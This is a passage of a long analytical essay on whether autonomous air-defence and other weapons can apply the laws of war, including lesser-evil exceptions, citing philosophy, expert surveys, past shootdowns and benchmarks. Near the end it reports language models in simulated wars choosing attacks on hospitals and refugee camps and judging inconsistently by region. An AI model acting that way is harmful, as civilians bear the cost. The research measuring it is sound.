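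A safety margin helped. When the software treated the cube as slightly larger than it was, the robot kept the law in 89% of runs. But such a margin always makes the robot stay further from the forbidden square. An air-defence system with the same caution would miss more exceptions.

A proof also doesn't settle what the words of a rule mean. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under different readings of the ban on the centre square. The robot obeyed the ban in about 66% of runs if any part of the cube counts, anywhere along its path, but in about 98% if only the final position of the cube's centre counts. They observe that a legislator drafting the rule would never have seen this choice. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), which describes efforts to verify that an uncrewed aircraft follows the rules of the air, reports that some passages of those rules also allow several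 interpretations. "Heading for an occupied building" could mean that the aircraft's present course crosses the building, or that its predicted point of impact lies inside.

The rules may also be wrong, even if they look right to the people who approve them. Dennis and Fisher built a smart home that used the doctrine of double effect and was supposed to evacuate people in a fire at night. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The program applied its rules correctly but would not evacuate anyone. People needed light to leave, so a bad effect (the lights being on) was the means to a good one, and the doctrine forbids using a bad effect this way. Dennis and Fisher's co-authors could not at first agree on how to fix the example.

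The same code could go wrong in the airliner case. Suppose the engineers give the passengers' deaths a value of −80, the safety of the shelter a value of 800 and the loss of the aircraft a value of 0. The system may fire because the deaths are not the means of saving the shelter. If the loss of the aircraft is instead valued at −1, a bad effect becomes the means of saving the shelter and the system must hold fire. Both versions would pass a proof that they follow the doctrine, so the value entered for the aircraft would decide whether the weapon fires.

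Formal methods can expose some mistakes of this kind before anyone uses the system. Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, translated Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars into a logic of obligations and derived undesirable consequences from them. This method works only if someone can recognise a consequence as undesirable, which is easy when an automated house leaves people in a fire but harder when people disagree about whether a killing is permissible.

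Learned judgement is the hardest to verify. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expects formal proof to be unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some components do not use explicit rules. It expects particular difficulty with systems that learn new ethical principles. Engineers can still place a verified limit on a learned component. For instance, a language model could assess an airliner while a simple program stopped the weapon from firing without two human authorisations. The proof would cover the limit but not the model's advice.

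### Proposals since 2025

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a use of machine-readable law for AI systems in general. Each system would be registered with an identified person who is accountable for it, and would have legal documents attached that a computer can execute. Before the system acts, software would compare the act with these documents and record the verdict. It could refer matters the documents do not resolve to a named person. For armed forces, the documents would include rules of engagement and mission plans, and an officer in the chain of command would be accountable. The proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper and lists testing in practice among its open questions.

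This resembles Arkin's governor but keeps a better record of who authorised what. Sending unresolved matters to a person sensibly handles unforeseen exceptions when there is time and somebody answers. But the system must first detect that its documents do not resolve the matter. A flat ban on firing at airliners appears to resolve the case of the captured airliner, so the software would have no reason to refer it to a person.

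Work on language models has concentrated on advising people. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sketches a chat assistant that would help an operator identify an eligible target while "implicitly" considering the rules of engagement. A human would remain the sole decision-maker. But if the rules are only implicit, the operator has no list of prohibitions to inspect, unlike in Arkin's system.

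The same paper shows one way to help the operator, using the example of a submarine's periscope. The software cannot classify a fishing boat as civilian or military. A coloured overlay shows that a harpoon on the boat has pushed the estimate towards "military", so the operator can discount the harpoon. Explanations like this may help operators catch a false input that a proof would miss, if they have time to look.

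Armed forces have begun buying language models to help with planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a March 2025 report by the news site DefenseScoop that US combatant commands were to receive generative AI for operational planning and wargaming. Such tools can influence which attacks a commander considers, even though they do not fire weapons.

Researchers have also built tests for such models. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions based on military doctrine and is meant to help procurement officers screen commercial models. It warns that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use, because the questions leave out sensor uncertainty, enemy deception and longer chains of decisions. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded another benchmark, *REBAR* (2026), for the ethical readiness of autonomous systems.

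*WARBENCH* (2026), which tests models on military scenarios, found that how often a model refused to take part was unrelated to how well it complied with the laws of war when it did. Arkin's governor refuses because a particular prohibition applies, and it can report which one. A language model's refusal may have nothing to do with the law, so engineers cannot rely on it in place of a coded rule. None of these works describes a fielded weapon that applies the laws of war as code, with or without a lesser-evil exception.

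## Can moral judgement in war be written down as rules?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that machines cannot acquire moral judgement from stated rules or from examples. Engineers who code the laws of war assume that people can state what makes a killing justified, or can at least show a machine enough examples. The philosophers wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold however good sensors and computers became, and that would not count equally against harmless machines such as driverless cars.

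They made two arguments. One, as Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, summarises it, is that human moral judgement is not codifiable and machines can only follow codes. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgement, for instance about whether civilian harm is excessive.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable. No set of rules that someone could apply without further moral judgement would always give the right answer.
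3. A machine can only follow a code.
4. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.
5. So no machine can make the decisions that killing in war requires.

Purves and his co-authors accepted that a machine might be less likely than a soldier to make factual mistakes, such as taking a camera for a rifle, or practical ones, such as firing too late. They thought it would still make moral mistakes, because it could have all the facts and not see that an attack would do excessive harm. They considered this a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh.

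### Why rules run out

Doubts about moral codes go back to Aristotle, who thought that generalisations about how to act hold only for the most part. He thought people also need *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. John McDowell revived the idea in 1979. He argued that there would be cases in which applying a moral code mechanically would strike us as wrong, however carefully the code was written.

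Jonathan Dancy went further with particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to give it back to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Similarly, a captured airliner's descent toward a city is normally a reason to fire, but it is a reason to hold fire if the crew has just radioed that they have retaken the cockpit and want to land.

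This does not show that a code is impossible, since a longer rule could say when a descent is a reason to fire and when it is a reason not to. Dancy would also have to show that such additions never end, which is much harder.

A person can doubt that moral judgement can be written down as rules without being a particularist. Kant believed in universal moral principles, but he noticed that a rule for applying rules would itself need applying, so at some point a person has to judge. Many utilitarians agree that it takes judgement to tell whether a rule fits a case. The claim that applying rules takes judgement is enough for step 2, and it is more modest and easier to believe than Dancy's.

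Lawyers know a version of this problem as open texture, a term that H. L. A. Hart made familiar in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. General words have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. Hart explained that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee, so somebody has to choose when such a case arises.

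Surrender is a wartime example. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands is a clear case. It is less clear whether the rule protects a soldier who raises both hands but keeps walking toward a checkpoint, or a platoon in which one soldier waves a white cloth while another keeps shooting. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers tried to surrender to an American drone that could only film them, a situation that hardly anyone drafting the Protocol in the 1970s would have had in mind.

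Hart still considered rules useful, because most cases fall in the core, where a rule's meaning is settled. A weapon could follow a coded rule on surrender correctly most of the time and still have no guidance for unclear cases at the fringe.

### Why exceptions are the hardest case

If drafters foresee a case where following a rule would be wrong, they can add an exception for it. The lesser-evil exceptions missing from a carefully drafted code are therefore mostly ones nobody thought of.

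Nothing guarantees that the list of conditions for firing on a captured airliner will ever be complete. The five conditions included a report of armed captors and at least 500 people in the building ahead, but none covered passengers fighting back. On 11 September 2001, passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by telephone what had happened to other hijacked aircraft and attacked their hijackers. If the passengers on the captured airliner were breaking down the cockpit door, all five conditions would still hold and the system would fire, although the passengers might have been about to save everyone. The drafters could add a sixth condition, but someone could then point out that the cargo might be toxic and that shooting the aircraft down could spread it over a hospital.

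The drafters could instead write one short clause that covers every case, such as "fire if this is necessary to prevent a much greater evil", but applying it takes moral judgement. Groff and Symons note in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that an Aristotelian can state a complete rule for acting well in a few words: "do what the phronimos would do". The *phronimos* is a person with practical wisdom, and such a rule is useful only to someone who already has that wisdom.

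An act consequentialist can avoid this difficulty by stating the exception as a calculation: fire if fewer people are likely to die. A system that overlooked the revolt in the cabin would then have made a factual mistake, not a moral one. Groff and Symons concede that little in their argument would convince a utilitarian or a Kantian. So whether exceptions can be written down as rules depends partly on which moral theory is true. A threshold deontologist, who has to judge how grave each wrong is, will find them much harder to code than someone who only counts deaths.

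The argument also has little force against a flat ban such as "never fire on an airliner", because applying it takes no moral judgement. A machine that follows the ban will hold fire even when an exception would be justified, but rule consequentialists who defend the ban already accept this.

### Machines that learn from examples

Step 3 uses the word "code" loosely. If it means a set of moral rules, the step is false. Every machine runs a program, but the program need not contain a rule about killing. A neural network's program mostly does arithmetic with numbers set during training, and no line in it states when civilian harm is excessive. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and machines have learned to recognise them from examples, so a skill can be learnable even if it can't be written down as rules.

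Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, argues that a mechanism could do moral interpretation, since the brain obeys the laws of physics like everything else. This supports the case against step 3 but doesn't refute step 2, because a physical process can produce good judgements even if nobody could write down moral rules that match them.

In law-of-war scholarship, MacIntosh's *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) similarly suggests exposing a robot to people's unsystematic moral reactions and letting it learn to copy them, even if none of us can say how we arrive at them. The training could also include correction. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret and respond to human blame.

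Groff and Symons doubt that copying good decisions could produce practical wisdom. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine trained on a large set of praiseworthy decisions might become as good as a nice teenager, someone who means well and has sound habits. But nice teenagers cannot tell when a rule should be broken and what to do instead. Such teenagers also tend to think in black and white and follow their peers, and Groff and Symons expect the same conformism from systems that match their outputs to what is normal in their training data. They would not let a person with only a teenager's judgement make combat decisions, and they see no reason to treat a machine differently.

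Their main reason is that a wise person can rank values of different kinds. Someone allocating medical resources sometimes has to put respect for the individual patient first and sometimes fairness across a population. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and your favourite band plays one concert in a distant city. A teenager might insist that you keep the promise, while many adults would forgive you for going. Engineers could train a machine on examples of each value, but it would still need a way to rank them. Further examples about priority might need ranking against something else in turn.

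People face the same regress, however. Children learn from cases how to rank a promise against a concert, without being taught a master principle, and a machine's training examples can include such rankings too. Groff and Symons illustrate the problem with Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow a short list of rules but that could not settle conflicts between them. Current language models, by contrast, routinely produce text about which of two principles should give way and why.

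Groff and Symons also argue on metaphysical grounds that a machine cannot have practical wisdom. They define practical wisdom as a power that no regular pattern of situation and response can describe, and they think such patterns are all a machine can have. If they are right, even a machine whose decisions were always right would not be wise. But a commander choosing between a machine and an officer needs to know how each would judge an unfamiliar case, and the commander cannot learn that from a definition.

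Writing in *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. A language model might only imitate moral reasoning, and a good record on familiar cases would not reveal this. An air-defence model, for example, might learn that officers approve firing when the description mentions captors and a crowded building. It would agree with the officers in every ordinary case but still fire while the passengers were breaking into the cockpit. Tests of competence would have to change the morally important details while leaving the rest of the description alone, and then do the reverse.

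Step 2 is still a problem for learned systems even though step 3 fails. If no rule captures good judgement, engineers cannot check the machine against one. They can only compare its answers with people's, and people disagree most about exceptions.

### Do soldiers do any better?

Step 1 seems to require more of machines than armies require of soldiers. MacIntosh points out that much moral instruction consists of rules of thumb, such as professional codes and rules of engagement. These do not cover every duty, but they usually lead people to act defensibly. Institutions also divide moral labour. A private does not decide whether the war is just, and a police officer is not expected to be able to select a jury. A machine would need only enough judgement for its own role, as long as the whole system worked well.

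Arandjelović suspects a double standard. He thinks moral judgement resists codification because people disagree with one another and with themselves, not because they have special insight. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* similarly draws on Arkin's work to argue that autonomous weapons need only do better than the average soldier, since soldiers commit war crimes frighteningly often. If inconsistency were the only obstacle, a code would be an improvement, but it doesn't explain the case of the passengers at the cockpit door. The list failed there because nobody had mentioned the revolt, though most people would agree that it matters as soon as someone did.

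Soldiers who follow simple rules can still notice when a rule doesn't fit the situation. They may not be allowed to break the rule, but they can hesitate or call a superior. A machine following a coded list gets no signal that a rule doesn't fit unless the drafters provided one.

The philosopher Susanne Burri argues, as Arandjelović reports, that a weapon need not be a sophisticated moral reasoner if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. She does not rely on comparing weapons with soldiers. An anti-missile gun on a ship far out at sea might meet her condition. Her argument answers step 5 for many weapons, because the commander makes the moral judgement beforehand. It helps little with exceptions, because a commander cannot confine a weapon to situations nobody has foreseen. Over a city with regular air traffic, the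 obvious way to meet Burri's condition is to forbid the system to fire on airliners, which brings back the ban.

### The case for automating the law

Unlike proponents of the codifiability argument, MacIntosh argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate as much of it as possible, including the law of war. In his view, the rule of law is supposed to make people live by principles that apply impartially to everyone, but the people who administer it are biased, impulsive and tired. Machines could be free of these failings. Fallible people would write the programs, but they could do so at leisure, with colleagues checking for mistakes and interest groups checking for bias. For example, a government might want to help one side in a civil war but fear that its allies would use any weapons it sent for revenge. It might do better to send autonomous weapons that it had programmed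 itself.

Hart's point about open texture seems to be an obstacle to writing moral judgement down as rules, and MacIntosh takes it seriously. He contrasts a rote conception of law, on which officials apply clear rules literally, with a deliberative one, on which they argue about what ambiguous rules mean. Parking fines fit the rote conception. For the deliberative one, he imagines a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations the parties propose, looks for earlier cases that support its choice, and tries another if it finds none. Someone who read only the judgment might find it respectable. MacIntosh concludes that machines can produce good enough law because "good enough is all that law ever is".

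He may be right that law is less precise than people imagine. But a judge who picks at random will decide similar cases differently, and the reason for automating the law was to make it impartial. The proposal also relies on parties to put forward interpretations, and nobody does that for the people in the shelter or the airliner in the two minutes before impact.

MacIntosh also imagines a program called "WebGeneral" that would authorise or refuse missions based on what platoon leaders report about the risk to soldiers, the risk to civilians and the importance of the target. He thinks a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier, because recognising objects is harder for a computer than applying rules to a description. But the platoon leaders would still be doing the hard part, since someone who types "risk to civilians: moderate" has already made much of the judgement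 that Purves and his co-authors have in mind.

MacIntosh largely agrees with his opponents about exceptions. He writes that knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and he doubts that another law always permits the breach. A robot that obeyed the law blindly would not fully understand it, so a machine that could take over the law completely would also need moral judgement. MacIntosh expects that engineers may one day supply it. He hopes for a theory that will unify all plausible moral intuitions, though moral philosophers have shown few signs of agreeing on one.

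### Killing for the right reasons

Even if a machine judged every case correctly, Purves and his co-authors would still object, because they hold that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. The just war tradition has long required this of rulers who start wars. Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the soldier's state of mind, and Nagel's account of hostility as a relation between people supports a similar view.

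*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, explains why a machine could not meet the requirement. On the most plausible views, acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require some form of conscious experience. If a weapon without these states spares a child, the child's innocence is not its reason for doing so. Arandjelović replies that a reason is just a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether that representation is in neurons or in a network's weights. On that definition even a thermostat comes close to having reasons, so the definition probably leaves out what the objection is about.

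To show why reasons matter, Purves and his co-authors compared autonomous weapons with two soldiers. One is a racist who kills only legitimate targets, but does it because he hates their ethnic group. The other is a sociopath, whose case Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The sociopath takes no pleasure in hurting people, but doesn't count their suffering as a reason against anything. He likes following orders, keeps to distinction and proportionality, and kills scores of enemy soldiers in a just war. Purves and his co-authors argue that anyone who would object to an army deliberately recruiting such men should also object to autonomous weapons.

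The racist is the weaker comparison, because a machine doesn't hate anyone. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original paper, grant that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, that would be a reason to replace them with machines. Arandjelović thinks professional soldiers rarely kill for the right reasons, because they have let institutions with a poor moral record choose whom they fight.

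The sociopath is more like a machine, but the case may seem disturbing for a different reason. Burri, in Arandjelović's account, notes that the sociopath behaves well only because his superiors give him acceptable orders. With a worse commander he would commit massacres, whereas a machine that by hypothesis always judges correctly would not. Once that worry is gone, it is unclear how much of the objection is left. Purves and his co-authors could point to an everyday example they borrow, in which giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. Motives do change what kind of act someone performs, but a spiteful gift may still be permissible. And if the people in the shelter could choose between a well-meaning officer and a machine that made fewer mistakes, the machine's lack of motives would probably not worry them much.

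### Driverless cars and the reasons of commanders

A driverless car may also have to choose whom to hit, and it can no more act for reasons than an autonomous weapon can. Purves and his co-authors replied that cars exist to transport people safely and rarely make lethal choices, whereas weapons make them all the time. They added that they would not mind much if the argument did count against cars, because any machine that makes such choices should meet a high standard.

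Dombrovszki finds neither difference convincing. He argues that the comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, because combatants are legitimate targets, and that the gap between cars and weapons is then small. This doesn't answer the objection, which concerns the reasons for killing anyone, including a legitimate target. His reply about purpose is stronger, because a country that uses autonomous weapons in a just war may do so to protect civilians and end the war sooner, which is as good a purpose as safe transport.

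Madock goes further and rejects the right-reasons argument itself. He imagines an ideal war in which machines fight other machines in a zone without civilians, while all the soldiers stay at home. He argues that this war must be permissible, yet the right-reasons argument would rule it out. But Purves and his co-authors were talking about decisions to kill people, and nobody dies in Madock's war. They also claimed only that there is a strong reason against autonomous weapons, and saving every soldier's life could easily outweigh it.

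The remaining reply is that someone other than the weapon can have the right reasons. Dombrovszki holds that, given the chain of command, it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. The weapon's similarity to a sociopath is then "not a bug, but a feature", since armies want machines that carry out orders without motives of their own. On Madock's account, the philosopher Michael Robillard might go further and treat the weapon as a social construction made up of the people behind it, not as an independent agent. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons, and denies that this is a good ground for preferring soldiers, even ideal ones.

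How well this reply works depends on how the weapon reaches its decision. Purves and his co-authors accept that their objection, oddly, doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, which makes no choices, but does apply to an improved mine that could recognise civilians and spare them. They think the lives saved could outweigh the objection. An air-defence system with a fixed list of exceptions is closer to the ordinary mine. Officials decided that saving 500 people justifies shooting down an airliner, and if they had good reasons, the system acts on their decision when it fires. A language model that weighed the case for itself could take account of the passengers at the cockpit door, which the list could not. But it might also fire because of considerations that no official had thought about, and then it would be hard to say whose reasons they were.

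## How reliably can people and machines recognise a justified exception?

Choosing a machine over an officer because it makes fewer mistakes requires measuring the mistakes of both. A crew facing the captured airliner must get the facts right, such as what the aircraft is and where its captors mean to take it. The crew must also judge whether saving 800 people justifies killing 80. Investigators can often establish the facts afterwards, but they have no comparable way to show that the judgement was right. Researchers have therefore measured how much experts agree.

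### How far experts agree

In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether experts apply proportionality consistently. Like a lesser-evil exception, proportionality requires people to decide how many deaths something is worth. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

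Each participant read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions stated that no less harmful attack would achieve the same result. Participants who thought the target legitimate then gave the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept. They could also answer that no deaths were acceptable, that almost any number was, or that they could not say. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, give the spread among those who named a number:

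| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

A quarter of these academics would accept at most 50 deaths to destroy the headquarters, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. A few very large answers pushed the officers' average for the headquarters above 11,000.

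The academics and officers understood the rule. They mostly avoided the extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target, while the public's answers did not differ reliably between the two targets. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers.

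An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, surveyed 331 legal experts about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements varied with the legally relevant facts, but also correlated strongly with their political preferences.

Some military lawyers object that surveys like these leave out the context a commander would have. A researcher conducting a similar survey replies, in Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, that a person with full context must still decide how much loss of life a military gain is worth. That is right, but the missing context could explain part of the spread in answers. Two officers who imagine different consequences of losing a headquarters may accept different numbers of deaths even if they value civilian lives equally.

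The airliner case might produce less disagreement, because lives are at stake on both sides of the comparison, or more, because absolutists and consequentialists would disagree about whether to compare them at all. Officers were not asked in any of these studies when they would break an unqualified rule.

### What to test a machine against

If a machine would accept 100 civilian deaths to destroy the headquarters, some experts would call it reckless and others too cautious. Engineers could require it to match the median answer, but they would have to choose between the officers' median of 50 and the academics' 125. They could instead allow any answer in the academics' middle range, but that would allow both 50 deaths and 500.

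Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, suggests judging how an army reached its decision and how it investigated the harm afterwards. Engineers could similarly test whether a machine looked for missing evidence and considered alternatives to firing. This would catch some careless decisions, though a careful process can still produce a bad decision. *In Bello Proportionality* expresses doubt that experts who disagree so widely can give soldiers practical guidance. It turns instead to virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, but that question is hard to turn into a set of correct answers for a test.

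For *WARBENCH*, three experts in military law broke each legal principle into a checklist of specific items, and language models used the checklists to mark other models' answers. In a trial on 27 scenarios, the markers matched human experts' verdicts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists, and 71.1% without them. But the experts had already settled many of the contested questions when they wrote the checklists. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, raises the related concern that armed forces are translating complex legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds.

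The most defensible approach is probably to test the machine's factual findings against what happened, and its decisions against a policy that named officials have openly adopted. If the policy allows an exception only when at least 500 people are in danger, engineers can measure how often the machine follows it, but that would not show whether 500 was the right number.

### Three mistaken shootdowns

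On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code.

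An operator had also reported a military code. He had probably left his equipment trained on the airport after the airliner took off, so it picked up a different aircraft. Crew members also told the captain that the airliner was descending. Fogarty's report suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Most of the ship's warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

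During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both men aboard died. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working, probably because of a power failure. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

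In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between batteries, and operating practices that relied heavily on automation and taught crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. Of the eleven targets the Patriots engaged, nine were enemy missiles and two were allied aircraft.

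On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher without properly realigning the radar, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner flying away from Tehran therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator took it for a threat, failed to reach the command centre, and fired without the permission his orders required. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions that led to it. The team also thought Iran's official account left too much unexplained.

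| Aircraft | Sensors and transponders | Software and displays | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Radar tracked the climb correctly | The large displays did not show altitude | Crew misreported the code and the altitude |
| Tornado | Its transponder was not working | Patriot classified it as a missile | Crew accepted the classification |
| Ukraine International 752 | Radar gave false bearings | Investigators did not blame the software | Crew failed to realign the radar, and the operator fired without permission |

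Automation would have had a different effect in each case. A machine using the *Vincennes*'s own data would have had no basis for classifying the airliner as diving. An automatic Patriot would probably still have fired on the Tornado, because the software had misclassified the aircraft. A machine with the Iranian unit's false bearings would have made the same error about direction, although engineers could have programmed it not to fire without permission.

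None of these was a false exception, because no crew knowingly fired on an airliner. A rule against firing on airliners would not have stopped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who thought they were firing on a fighter. Defenders who mistake an airliner for a fighter may destroy it under either a ban or a policy of allowing exceptions. The false-exception rate covers only harmless airliners that defenders recognise as airliners but destroy because they think captors are using them to attack.

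Korean Air Flight 85 came closer to that. On 11 September 2001, after a misunderstanding with controllers, its pilots set their transponder to the hijacking code. Fighters escorted the airliner to Whitehorse in Canada, and the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, later said he had authorised them to shoot it down if necessary. There were no hijackers. A system that treated the code as proof of a hijacking would have wrongly registered one of its conditions for firing as met.

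### The school in Minab

Records can mislead a targeting system as badly as sensors can. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed signs of civilian use by 2019, but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

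The cause is still disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had relied too heavily on Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, and had expected it to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and no public evidence shows that an AI system chose the target by itself. If the reports are accurate, a rule against attacking schools would not have helped, because the database still listed the site as military.

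### Language models and the laws of war

Language models do best when someone openly asks them to break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

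GPT-4o did much worse when it had to make a series of decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each war, one model played all six countries and chose up to three actions per country in each of 14 turns. The 30 possible actions ranged from diplomacy to bombing, and five were attacks on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

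Gemini attacked a civilian target at least once in 16.7% of its wars, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7%. Each war involved up to 252 choices, so even Llama's average of 3.47 civilian attacks was only about 1.4% of them. A low error rate per decision can still produce violations in most wars. Expected civilian deaths per attack on a civilian or dual-use target also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

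The menu may have made civilian attacks look like legitimate moves in a game, and the simulation did not test whether a model could recognise a lesser evil. But the contrast with GPT-4o's refusals shows why it is not enough to test models only with openly unlawful requests, since few decisions in a real war are presented that way.

*WARBENCH* tested newer models in January and February 2026, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Its compliance score is the share of decisions involving a legal constraint in which the model recommended a lawful option.

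| Model | Compliance with IHL |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 31.0% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%. Models that did not mention a legal constraint were more likely to break it. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five that supported it, and Claude reached 94.5%.

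The last three models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, so a weapon that had lost its communications might have to rely on something like them. Compressing them to save memory made them worse. Llama 3.2-3B's score fell from 31.0% to 7.5% in its most compressed form, and the model still took about 17 seconds to answer.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the scores will probably rise, but they will still measure compliance with the ordinary rules. Any model that broke a rule for a good reason would lose marks, so a perfect score could mean that the model never makes justified exceptions.

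### When the description changes

A reliable system should give the same answer to the same dilemma, however someone describes it. When Drinkall changed only the region in the simulations, Gemini attacked dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Llama attacked them 48% more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Refusals also varied by region in *WARBENCH*, where the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union outside the Baltic.

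The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a representative sample of Americans. The models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to act to whether to refrain. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should the system fire?" and to "Should the system hold fire?"

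*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses 1,152 scenarios, each setting an action against a human right. The scenarios vary in language, severity and whether there is a state of emergency. Engineers could adapt this design for air defence, where the answer should depend on the severity but not on the language.

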